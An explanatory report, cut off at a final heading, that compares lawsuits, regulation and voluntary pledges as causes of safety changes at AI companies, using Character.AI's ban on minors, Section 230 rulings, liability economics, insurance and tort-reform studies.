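# Lawsuits, Regulation and Voluntary Commitments as Causes of Safety Changes at AI Companies

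## What is being compared, and what counts as a lasting safety change?

Lawsuits, regulation and voluntary commitments all push AI companies to make their products safer. Injured people and state governments bring lawsuits, while legislatures and agencies impose regulation. Voluntary commitments are public promises about safety that no law or court order requires a company to make. The three tend to occur around the same time, so it is seldom obvious which of them led to a given change, or whether the change will last once attention shifts.

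Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI-generated characters, announced on October 29, 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations within a month. By then several families were suing the company, one of them over the suicide of a 14-year-old, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was questioning seven firms about chatbots and children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). California had enacted a law on companion chatbots earlier that month, and two US senators had announced a bill to ban such companions for minors the day before, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company presented the step as its own decision. It cited news reports and regulators' questions but not the lawsuits, as Dupré noted in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It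 Will Ban Minors*. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the court cases. It is therefore unclear which pressure led to the ban.

### Three instruments

Private lawsuits over AI products rest mostly on negligence and product liability, two bodies of law much older than AI. Negligence is a claim that someone suffered harm because the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a company responsible for harm caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old, brought both claims against Character.AI, as well as one under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press, which tracks technology cases.

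States sue through their attorneys general, who are their chief legal officers, usually under consumer-protection laws that prohibit treating the public unfairly or deceiving it. NAAG, the attorneys general's national association, describes these laws as very broad. Massachusetts alleges both unfairness and deception in its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the state claims that Instagram's design is unfair because it exploits young users' susceptibility to addiction, and that Meta's statements about keeping out underage users were deceptive. States can also plead public nuisance, a claim that conduct unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. Unlike a grieving family, an attorney general can demand documents before filing suit. Open Casebook's law teaching text *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* counts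 this among the office's most powerful tools.

Regulation reverses the order, because a legislature or agency writes the standard for every firm in scope before anyone enforces it. In the United States, federal law can also displace a state's rules on the same matter, which is called pre-emption. Voluntary commitments in AI range from joint pledges to safety frameworks, the policies in which a company publishes which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

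| | Who starts it | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | An injured person or family | Judges and juries, case by case, after the harm | The plaintiff's lawyers, using court powers to obtain documents | Damages, sometimes a court order |
| State lawsuit | An attorney general | A legislature in broad terms; a court fills in the detail | The attorney general, and the court if it issues an order | Penalties, surrender of profits, court orders |
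| Regulation | A legislature or agency | The same body, in advance | An agency or attorney general | Fines, orders to comply |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | The company | The company, plus any outsiders it lets in | Bad publicity, and a deception claim if the promise misled people |

### The course of a US civil case

A plaintiff opens a case by filing a complaint that describes the alleged wrong and the remedy sought. The federal judiciary's guide for journalists, on the U.S. Courts website, lists three main remedies: a declaration of the parties' rights, an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and money. Compensatory damages make up for a loss, while punitive damages punish the defendant and warn others. Only an injunction directly obliges a company to change a product. When Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, it asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties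 and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

In federal court the defendant generally has 21 days to respond, and a large company's first response is often a motion to dismiss. Its lawyers argue that the law would offer no remedy even if everything in the complaint were true, so the judge assumes the plaintiff's facts when ruling on the motion. The U.S. District Court (2025) in Florida did this in Garcia's case, granting the defendants' motions in part and denying them in part. The ruling let the case continue, but the court made no finding that a chatbot had contributed to a death. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group involved in the case, presents the decision as showing that the law can treat AI as a product. That interpretation is fair, but the decision was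 one trial judge's view at an early stage.

Online companies can invoke Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. According to Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), it blocks a claim when the defendant provides or uses an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information came from someone else. A service that "materially contributes" to what makes the content unlawful loses the protection. Plaintiffs who challenge a service's design rather than users' posts have had mixed results.

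A chatbot may not meet the third condition, because the company's own model composes the words. This question came up during argument at the Supreme Court, and the Congressional Research Service later devoted a separate paper to it. AI companies have not been eager for courts to answer it. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law and never invoked Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* attributes this to caution, since a court might have ruled that a model's output is not speech at all, and OpenAI would then have lost its free-speech defense too.

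Social media companies do rely on Section 230, but it protected them less well in 2026. Massachusetts' highest court rejected Meta's version of the argument in April. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that on August 10 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the section gives companies a defense against liability but not immunity from the lawsuit itself. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 protects the features at issue. They held only that they could not hear the appeal until the trial court finishes, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a digital rights group that had filed a brief on the plaintiffs' side. The wait still burdens the companies, because they have to go through discovery.

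Discovery is the stage in which each side must hand over documents and give sworn testimony. It lets a family compel a company to show what its staff knew and when, a power that an attorney general has even before suing. But the public does not automatically learn what the lawyers find. Journalists have no right to attend the sworn interviews, and the evidence that the parties exchange does not become part of the trial record unless someone introduces it. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides without a trial because the parties no longer dispute any fact that matters.

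Claims that survive go to trial, where the plaintiff must persuade the jury that they are more likely true than not, a much lower bar than in a criminal case. When thousands of people sue over the same products, courts often try one case first, called a bellwether, to give both sides an idea of what the rest may be worth. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who blamed her depression on social media addiction. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Awards of this size are trivial for such companies individually, but would add up to a substantial sum if all the waiting plaintiffs received them.

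But the great majority of civil cases end before trial, and judges encourage the parties to reach agreement, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains. A settlement is an agreement that ends the lawsuit, usually without an admission of fault and often on secret terms. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with the same young woman before her trial began. Companies can also settle during a trial, as Meta did when it agreed to pay up to $17 billion in a child safety case after a week in court (Cobb, 2026, *Meta Settles Landmark Child Safety Case for Up to $17 Billion*).

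A settlement's effect on safety depends on whether it has injunctive terms, which require conduct rather than payment, and on who can enforce them. If the settlement is an ordinary contract, only the parties can act on a breach, and they may have to bring a new suit. In a consent judgment, the court enters the settlement as its own order. The plaintiff can then go back to the same court to enforce it, and a company that ignores the terms risks punishment for contempt.

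### Five questions about a change

A company that announces a safety measure has, at that moment, produced an announcement. To count as a durable safety change, the measure has to do well on five questions:

1. Is the change in force?
2. Can outsiders check it?
3. Can the company drop it alone?
4. Has it outlasted the pressure?
5. Has harm fallen?

Character.AI's ban does poorly on most of these questions so far. On the first, the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company restricts only users who report being under 18, and that children still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. This is one side's account, filed weeks after the ban nominally took effect. The second depends on the company's age assurance, meaning its methods of estimating or verifying a user's age. When the ban was announced, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia, complained that Character.AI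 had not explained how its method would work. On the third, Anand told TIME he was "pretty sure" that the company would bring the chats back for minors once the technology had improved, and no one outside the company could veto that decision.

The fourth question is about time, and the ban has hardly been tested on it because a new source of pressure began as another ended. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in early January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), just as Kentucky was filing its suit.

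Harm is the hardest of the five to measure and the only one that matters for its own sake. A company can comply fully with a measure that helps nobody. A measure can also move the harm elsewhere. Anand worried that teenagers would drift to platforms with fewer restrictions, and if they did, a fall in incidents at Character.AI would overstate the benefit. Harm should therefore be counted among all the people at risk, whichever platform they use. Such counts seldom exist, so a change often has to be judged on the first four questions, with the fifth left unanswered.

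### Inferring the cause

When a company makes a safety change a year after a family sues it over a death, the lawsuit may be the reason, but any of the news stories, hearings and bills that followed the same death could have prompted the change without it. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the companies with the worst problems, which have the most to fix whether or not they are sued. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations, though none is decisive alone.

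The order of events can rule out some causes. Kentucky's lawsuit was the first by a state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), but it was filed more than two months after the ban, so the filing cannot have caused the ban. Fear of such a suit could have, though that is harder to prove. In August 2025, some ten months after Garcia sued, Anand was still publicly defending the app's disclaimers and describing his six-year-old daughter's enthusiasm for it. If his public position reflected his actual one, the company changed its mind mainly because of something that happened between August and late October, and the original filing looks less important than later events. Yet the suit may have influenced the company indirectly, through those events. Garcia testified at a Senate hearing on chatbot harms in September,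 and Josh Hawley, one of the senators behind October's bill, was proposing the kind of restriction that Character.AI then adopted.

A second kind of evidence comes from comparison with firms that nobody sued. If they made the same change at the same time, the lawsuit probably added little. Meta, for example, announced controls that autumn to let parents block their children from chatting with its AI characters. Character.AI, which families were suing over children's chats with its characters, went much further and closed those chats to minors altogether. This difference is what one would expect if lawsuits matter, but Meta is a poor comparison because it had its own scandal over chatbots that flirted with children, it faced thousands of suits over social media, and AI characters are a small part of its business but all of Character.AI's. A cleaner comparison needs many firms, or a law that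 applies in some places and not in others.

Internal documents from before the decision are better evidence than public explanations, because they can show what managers weighed. A company with cases pending has a reason not to credit the plaintiffs in public. Anand's alternative explanation was new research on the risks of long-term chatbot use, which he described as only one of the contributing factors. However, the best documents come out through discovery, and a settlement can keep them from ever becoming public.

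Finally, if a company reverses a safety change soon after the lawsuits against it end, that is strong evidence that the lawsuits were keeping the change in place. If the change persists, the reason is harder to determine. The company may have believed in it all along, undoing it may be expensive, or some other threat may remain.

Changes are also harder to sort by instrument than the table above suggests, because one instrument can turn into another. A settlement starts as a lawsuit, but the company negotiates its terms, and those terms can work like a regulation even though no legislature voted on them. Food companies that settled with attorneys general in the late 1980s and early 1990s agreed to change their advertising nationwide, according to NAAG's history of such cases. NAAG also says a 2002 settlement of nearly $500 million with the lender Household Finance helped set new industry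 standards by limiting the penalties borrowers paid for repaying a home loan early.

A company can also use a pledge to get ahead of a law. Andy Burrows, who heads the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a girl who took her own life, said of the ban in BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that the company was "choosing to act now before regulators make them". If he is right, the ban was voluntary in form but caused by the threat of regulation. A pledge can also lead to a lawsuit if a state argues that the company deceived the public by failing to keep it. It is therefore usually most informative to classify a safety measure by what the company would face for abandoning it. A promise written into a consent judgment binds the company much as a statute would, even if the promise first appeared in a blog post.

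## How could the threat of being sued make a company safer?

A company may keep a safety measure it dislikes because dropping it would cost more in lawsuits. Economists treat having to pay for harm as a price on causing it, which gives a company a reason to prevent harm before anyone sues. If companies were fully rational and courts always made them pay in full, each would add precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from this ideal case and lists the ways real industries depart from it.

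### Deterrence in numbers

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $40 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm. The public would gain from it, but the company compares the $40 million with the liability it avoids, which may be much smaller than the harm. If victims recover compensation for 10% of the harm, the safeguard saves the company only $10 million, so the company would not adopt it. If they recover 50%, the company saves $50 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

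Delay can reverse that result. Suppose the company would make the payment six years later, and it discounts future money at 10% a year, meaning that it regards $110 next year as worth $100 today. The $50 million is then worth $50 million ÷ 1.1⁶, or about $28 million, and the company drops the safeguard again. Victims would have to recover about 71% of the harm to change its mind. Some states add interest to awards, which offsets part of this effect. In general, a company that cares only about money adopts a safeguard when

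cost < harm prevented × share recovered ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years of delay)

| Share recovered | Delay | Liability avoided, in today's money | Worth $40 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | $10 million | No |
| 50% | None | $50 million | Yes |
| 50% | 6 years | About $28 million | No |

The share is below 100% partly because some victims never learn that a product contributed to their injury, others cannot prove it or cannot afford to try, and many settle for less than they lost. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that so few tort cases (civil claims for injury) reach trial that almost none produce a precedent. Settlements still deter because they cost money, but other companies learn little from them about what a court would have expected of them.

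The share of the harm that a company expects to pay for also depends on the legal standard. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless, but most of the evidence is inside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would remove this burden for the worst accidents through strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, which also gives it a reason to look for precautions that no plaintiff or judge would have thought of. Punitive damages can also increase the amount a company expects to pay. If only one victim in ten recovers damages, awards of ten times the loss make the company's expected payment equal to the full harm.

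Liability costs that are too high or too unpredictable also cause harm. According to Ball, by the 1980s American vaccine and airplane makers, day-care providers and many others could not afford liability insurance, or sometimes could not get it at all. A company in that position may withdraw a useful product instead of making it safer.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company can pay at most $20 billion, its expected liability is only $200 million a year, even if courts work perfectly and without delay. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $300 million a year would prevent far more harm than it cost, but the company would expect to lose $100 million a year by adopting it. A measure that halved the damage to $50 billion without making the accident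 less likely would save the company nothing, because the accident would still bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, argues in Noema magazine that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm beyond the point of bankruptcy. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof."

Trout examined which AI companies a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, choosing that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money after a disaster. These judgments rest on 2025 figures and may already be out of date for the fastest-growing firms.

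Trout had expected insolvency to be the industry's main distortion but concluded that it is not. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence. This is a thought experiment rather than evidence, but it raises a difficulty for the model, which assumes that managers calculate expected losses and act on the result. Evidence from other industries on whether companies respond to liability in this way is mixed.

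### Documents, court orders, publicity and investors

Some of a lawsuit's influence does not depend on damages. Discovery can reveal that an engineer warned of a danger in a memo and a manager did nothing. The memo strengthens the next plaintiff's case, and regulators and reporters may read it if a lawyer introduces it at trial. Managers who expect this have a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to keep warnings out of writing or avoid commissioning studies that might produce them. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

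An injunction can require a company to adopt the $40 million safeguard even if the company found it unprofitable. However, the order covers only what the lawyers thought to ask for, and an AI product may have changed a lot two years later.

Bad publicity drives away customers and staff, and it arrives much sooner than a verdict. It gives companies the strongest reason to fix faults that customers notice. Trout argues that competition already pushes AI companies to reduce their chatbots' invented facts, because unreliable answers put buyers off. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no comparable market advantage, so companies need more pressure from liability to do it, but insolvency also weakens that pressure most in these cases.

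Investors may eventually pay for lawsuits too. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI has considered setting aside some of its investors' money to cover claims. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, though that case was about copyright, not injury. Investors whose money may go to plaintiffs have a reason to ask about safety before they invest, but neither example shows that any of them did.

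### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents wants fewer of them. It can charge riskier companies more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards. Premiums are due every year, so insurance can also fix the problem of delay by making a company pay now for the risk of a verdict years away. Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that American insurers have long regulated industries in this way. For example, building owners follow fire codes mainly because they could not otherwise get fire insurance.

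But insurance also weakens deterrence, because a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Insurance makes a company safer overall only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

Most insurers have so far preferred not to cover AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, according to Allen, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of requests to remove AI from existing types of policy. Specialist AI policies pay out $25–50 million at most. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, though one of the people behind that report put the figure significantly lower. EconoFact, which publishes explainers by economists,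 notes that insurers have little data for predicting large AI losses. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

When a policy excludes a risk, the company bears its own losses, which removes the moral hazard, but the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect how the company manages that risk. Trout proposes that the government require insurance only for catastrophic risks, through a specialized insurer that the AI developers would ideally own together. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has an interest in the question, although the company did not fund the research.

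### When liability works better than regulation

The standard framework for choosing between liability and regulation comes from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. He identified four conditions that matter: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. The table applies these conditions to two AI dangers, a chatbot that encourages a user's self-harm and an accident that kills thousands of people.

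| Condition | Liability does better when | Chatbot self-harm | Catastrophic AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than officials do | Leans toward liability | Unclear |
| Ability to pay | The company can cover the whole loss | Favors liability at large companies | Favors regulation |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can find and sue whoever harmed them | Mixed | Favors regulation |
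| Running costs | Occasional lawsuits cost less than constant supervision | Mixed | Leans toward regulation |

In self-harm cases, the company has the conversations and can test changes to its own product, while an agency would have to ask for the data. The company can also hire clinicians, who may know more about suicide than its engineers do. A large developer can easily pay damages for a death, even punitive ones. But the threat of a suit is weaker because a family may never find the conversations, and one that does still has to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. Long trials over similar facts are also expensive, so a simple rule for all chatbots might be cheaper once courts and companies know what helps.

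The knowledge condition is harder to apply to a catastrophe. Developers know their own models best, but governments have secret information about weapons that developers lack, and nobody can estimate the odds of a catastrophe well. The other conditions more clearly favor regulation. The harm could exceed the company's assets, and survivors might be unable to show which model was responsible, especially if systems from several companies interacted. Supervision should also cost fairly little relative to the potential harm, because only a few companies build the most powerful models.

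Shavell concluded that liability is suited to typical accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), presents a mathematical model in which regulators know too little to set perfect rules, and liability deters too weakly because some companies escape suits or cannot pay. In this model, using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone.

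### Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe, which a bankrupt company would never pay. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can afford, and the same failing could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

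In the earlier example, the company imposes $1 billion of expected harm a year but expects to pay only $200 million, a gap of $800 million. Suppose the same weakness causes a minor accident one year in five. Punitive damages of $4 billion for each minor accident, which the company could pay, would then add $800 million a year to its expected costs and close the gap. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk on the framework, Weil combines these damages with strict liability, like that for blasting and keeping wild animals, and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

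No court has used punitive damages like this, and Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, an award of $4 billion would be 80 times the compensation. A legislature could authorize such awards, but they would still have to be constitutional.

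Trout also doubts the signal would be clear enough to change behavior, since a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Trout proposes instead that the government insure the part of the risk that private insurers can't cover, and charge each developer a premium based on that risk. This would reduce litigation, but someone would still have to estimate the same probability. A specialist agency would probably do this better than a jury, though it would face more lobbying.

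Companies might also prevent minor accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and argues that the size of an award should depend heavily on how closely the accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a company saves the most money by fixing weaknesses that could lead to catastrophe. That is the right incentive, but it requires courts to know even more about how AI systems fail.

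In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that the method also has trouble with dangers that give no warning, because without a near miss there is no case in which to award the damages. Weil adds that a leading developer cannot be held liable when its progress prompts rivals to cut corners, because charging it for their accidents would be neither fair nor practical.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answered that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. The disagreement is partly about what to expect of regulators. For catastrophes, Shavell's conditions favor using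 liability to fill gaps, unless near misses are common and courts can estimate the risks they reveal.

### Liability proposals in 2025 and 2026

In the fall of 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. One reason is that courts have yet to settle how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the business that uses it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Weil warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would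 be a crime if a person did it.

Several bills try to address this gap. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over harm from AI systems, without specifying which precautions developers must take. A Senate discussion draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A September draft would also impose a duty of care, and it would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

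The October 2026 bills focus on agents. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

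In the terms of the model, most of these proposals raise the share of harm that victims can recover but do less about insolvency. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly addresses insolvency. It covers accidents that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the AI model would be liable for the whole loss, so victims could turn to a solvent developer if another went bankrupt. If all of the developers together could not pay, some of the loss would still go uncompensated.

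### Why a company might keep a promise

No court makes a company keep a voluntary commitment, so the company has to want to keep it. It has a financial reason to keep it when doing so would cost less than the damage to its reputation from breaking it. That damage depends on whether anyone would notice. It is easy to check whether a company published test results by the date it promised, but almost any conduct could be said to fit a promise to take safety seriously.

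Companies also make promises in the hope of preventing new laws. If legislators think an industry is handling a problem well, they may decide not to regulate it, which leaves the companies more control over the details. This motive is strongest while a law seems likely. It weakens when a bill fails or a government rules out new safeguards, as President Trump has done. It also weakens once a law passes, unless the law requires what the companies had promised. Each company is also tempted to leave the work to the others, since all of them benefit if the legislature doesn't act.

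Competition from companies that make no safety promises can lead others to break theirs. If customers cannot tell the difference, a rival without the $40 million safeguard can charge less or spend the money on a better model. Delay may matter more than money in AI, because a company that spends two extra months on testing can lose its lead. Trout points out that the heads of the leading companies appear to believe the race will decide humanity's future. A manager who believes this can break a promise with a clear conscience, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise win.

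A shared reputation partly works in the opposite direction. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident turned the public against the American nuclear industry. Careful companies therefore have a reason to watch the careless ones and push for common standards. But a careless company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation, and one such company is enough to cause a disaster.

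Liability also affects companies' promises. A precise commitment gives a future plaintiff something to measure the company against, which makes the commitment harder to break but also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

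## What do studies across industries find about liability and pledges?

If the threat of lawsuits makes people more careful, injuries should rise when a legislature makes lawsuits less profitable. American states have passed many "tort reforms", laws that limit what injured people can recover. Because different states passed them in different years, researchers can compare injuries in states that changed their law with injuries in states that did not. They can similarly compare companies that joined voluntary programs with companies that stayed out.

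### How the comparisons work

Suppose preventable injuries rise from 100 to 120 per 10,000 hospital stays in states that adopt caps on malpractice awards, and from 100 to 105 over the same period in states that don't. The rise in the second group suggests that about 5 of the 20 extra injuries would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the caps is the remaining 15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as older patients in one of them, and of any change that affects both equally, such as a new surgical technique.

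The estimate will be wrong if injury trends in the reforming states already differed from those in other states. States also tend to pass several reforms at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. When only a few states adopt a reform, one unusual state can account for most of the result.

A study of one state's change in liability law could also find no effect even if liability as a whole had a large one, mainly with manufacturers. A surgeon works in one state and answers to its courts, but a carmaker sells the same model in all fifty and may not redesign it just because one state changed its law.

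### Hospitals after malpractice caps

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering and other losses that have no market price. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that adopted no cap in that period, using hospital records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 measures of patient safety.

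The effect was large. In a 2020 version of the study, injuries rose by 16% while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022). That is about half a percent more injuries for each 1% drop in payouts. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft for the law journal Jotwell, noted that care worsened gradually and that deaths did not measurably increase.

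Engstrom also explained why the result is surprising. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. Nearly all doctors carry insurance, and their premiums usually do not depend on their individual records. Doctors therefore pay for a tiny share of the harm, so under the deterrence model a cap should make little difference to them. Hospitals may have responded more than individual doctors, or doctors may fear lawsuits more than the odds justify. Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in the five states could be responsible.

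Most other malpractice studies found smaller effects or no clear effect. Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national hospital surveys from 1979 to 2005 and estimated that liability plays at most a modest role in the quality of care. A 2020 review of 37 studies by Michelle Mello and colleagues concluded that most showed no significant link between higher liability risk and better care. Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small to detect a realistic effect, and that all but one of the tort reform studies had estimates in the direction of worse care when liability fell. This is a fair criticism, because results that are consistent with no effect are often also consistent with a 10% effect. Zabinski and Black's study is the best evidence that malpractice liability prevents injuries, but it covers only one profession and five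 states that adopted reforms.

### Deaths at work and deaths by accident

Workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries on the job, usually through insurance, whether or not they were careless. Moore and Viscusi, in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that without the system the rate of fatal accidents would rise by over 20%. They extrapolated this figure from differences in benefits rather than measuring what happened when a state abolished the system. Still, it fits the deterrence model well. Because workers don't have to prove fault, employers pay for a much larger share of workplace injuries than doctors do of medical injuries, and they pay sooner. If the premium also depends on the employer's own safety record, each accident prevented saves the employer money.

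By contrast, Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, associated eight kinds of tort reform with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall. They followed accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, in every state from 1981 to 2000 and compared states before and after the reforms. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services cheaper and easier to obtain, and that people take more care when they expect less compensation. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

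The result depends heavily on whether the analysis allows for a separate steady trend in each state's deaths. When Rubin and Shepherd included these trends, most of the benefit shrank or vanished.

| Reform | Change in accidental deaths, main estimate | Change after allowing for each state's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
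| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest for the period before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling the jury about the victim's insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

In the last column, only the 3.6% increase is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it comes from the reform that can let an injurer pay nothing. Allowing for trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so the other reforms may still have had an effect, but the column makes the figure of 24,000 lives hard to rely on. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), by the same researchers, found the opposite for road deaths, a net increase of about 7,500.

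Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states weakened the rule that lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. They interpret this as a sign that the reform made potential injurers more careful, so deaths can fall after a tort reform even if deterrence works. AI bills that would make every developer behind a model liable for the whole loss could therefore make developers less careful. The effect depends on whether courts can observe how careful each company was and on how the companies' actions combine to cause the harm.

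### What the reviews conclude

van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, brought together reviews of the evidence from several areas of law. In all but one they judged it inconclusive, meaning that the studies showed neither that liability deters nor that it fails to. Car accidents are typical. Some places replaced lawsuits between drivers with "no-fault" insurance, under which each victim claims from an insurer directly. Six studies found 2% to 15% more fatal accidents afterward, while five found no effect.

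The exception was the liability of company directors to their shareholders. Directors with insurance against such suits took more risks, for example by overpaying for other companies. Interviews with insurers and corporate risk managers indicated that the insurers did not monitor the companies' conduct. This weakens the case for relying on insurers to supervise AI developers, although an insurer covering catastrophic accidents might have more reason to inspect.

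Most of the research measures what happens when liability falls, but plaintiffs and legislators who want AI companies to be more careful are trying to raise it. Raising liability may not change safety by as much as lowering it does. A hospital that has already trained its staff and bought safer equipment may keep most of the benefit after a cap on damages, whereas a company facing lawsuits for the first time has to develop its precautions from scratch.

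van Rooij and Brownlee also draw on criminology, where the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. In one laboratory game, players could claim damages from others who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not keep the players cooperating. Cooperation improved only when claims were likely enough to succeed or when the damages were three times the normal amount.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

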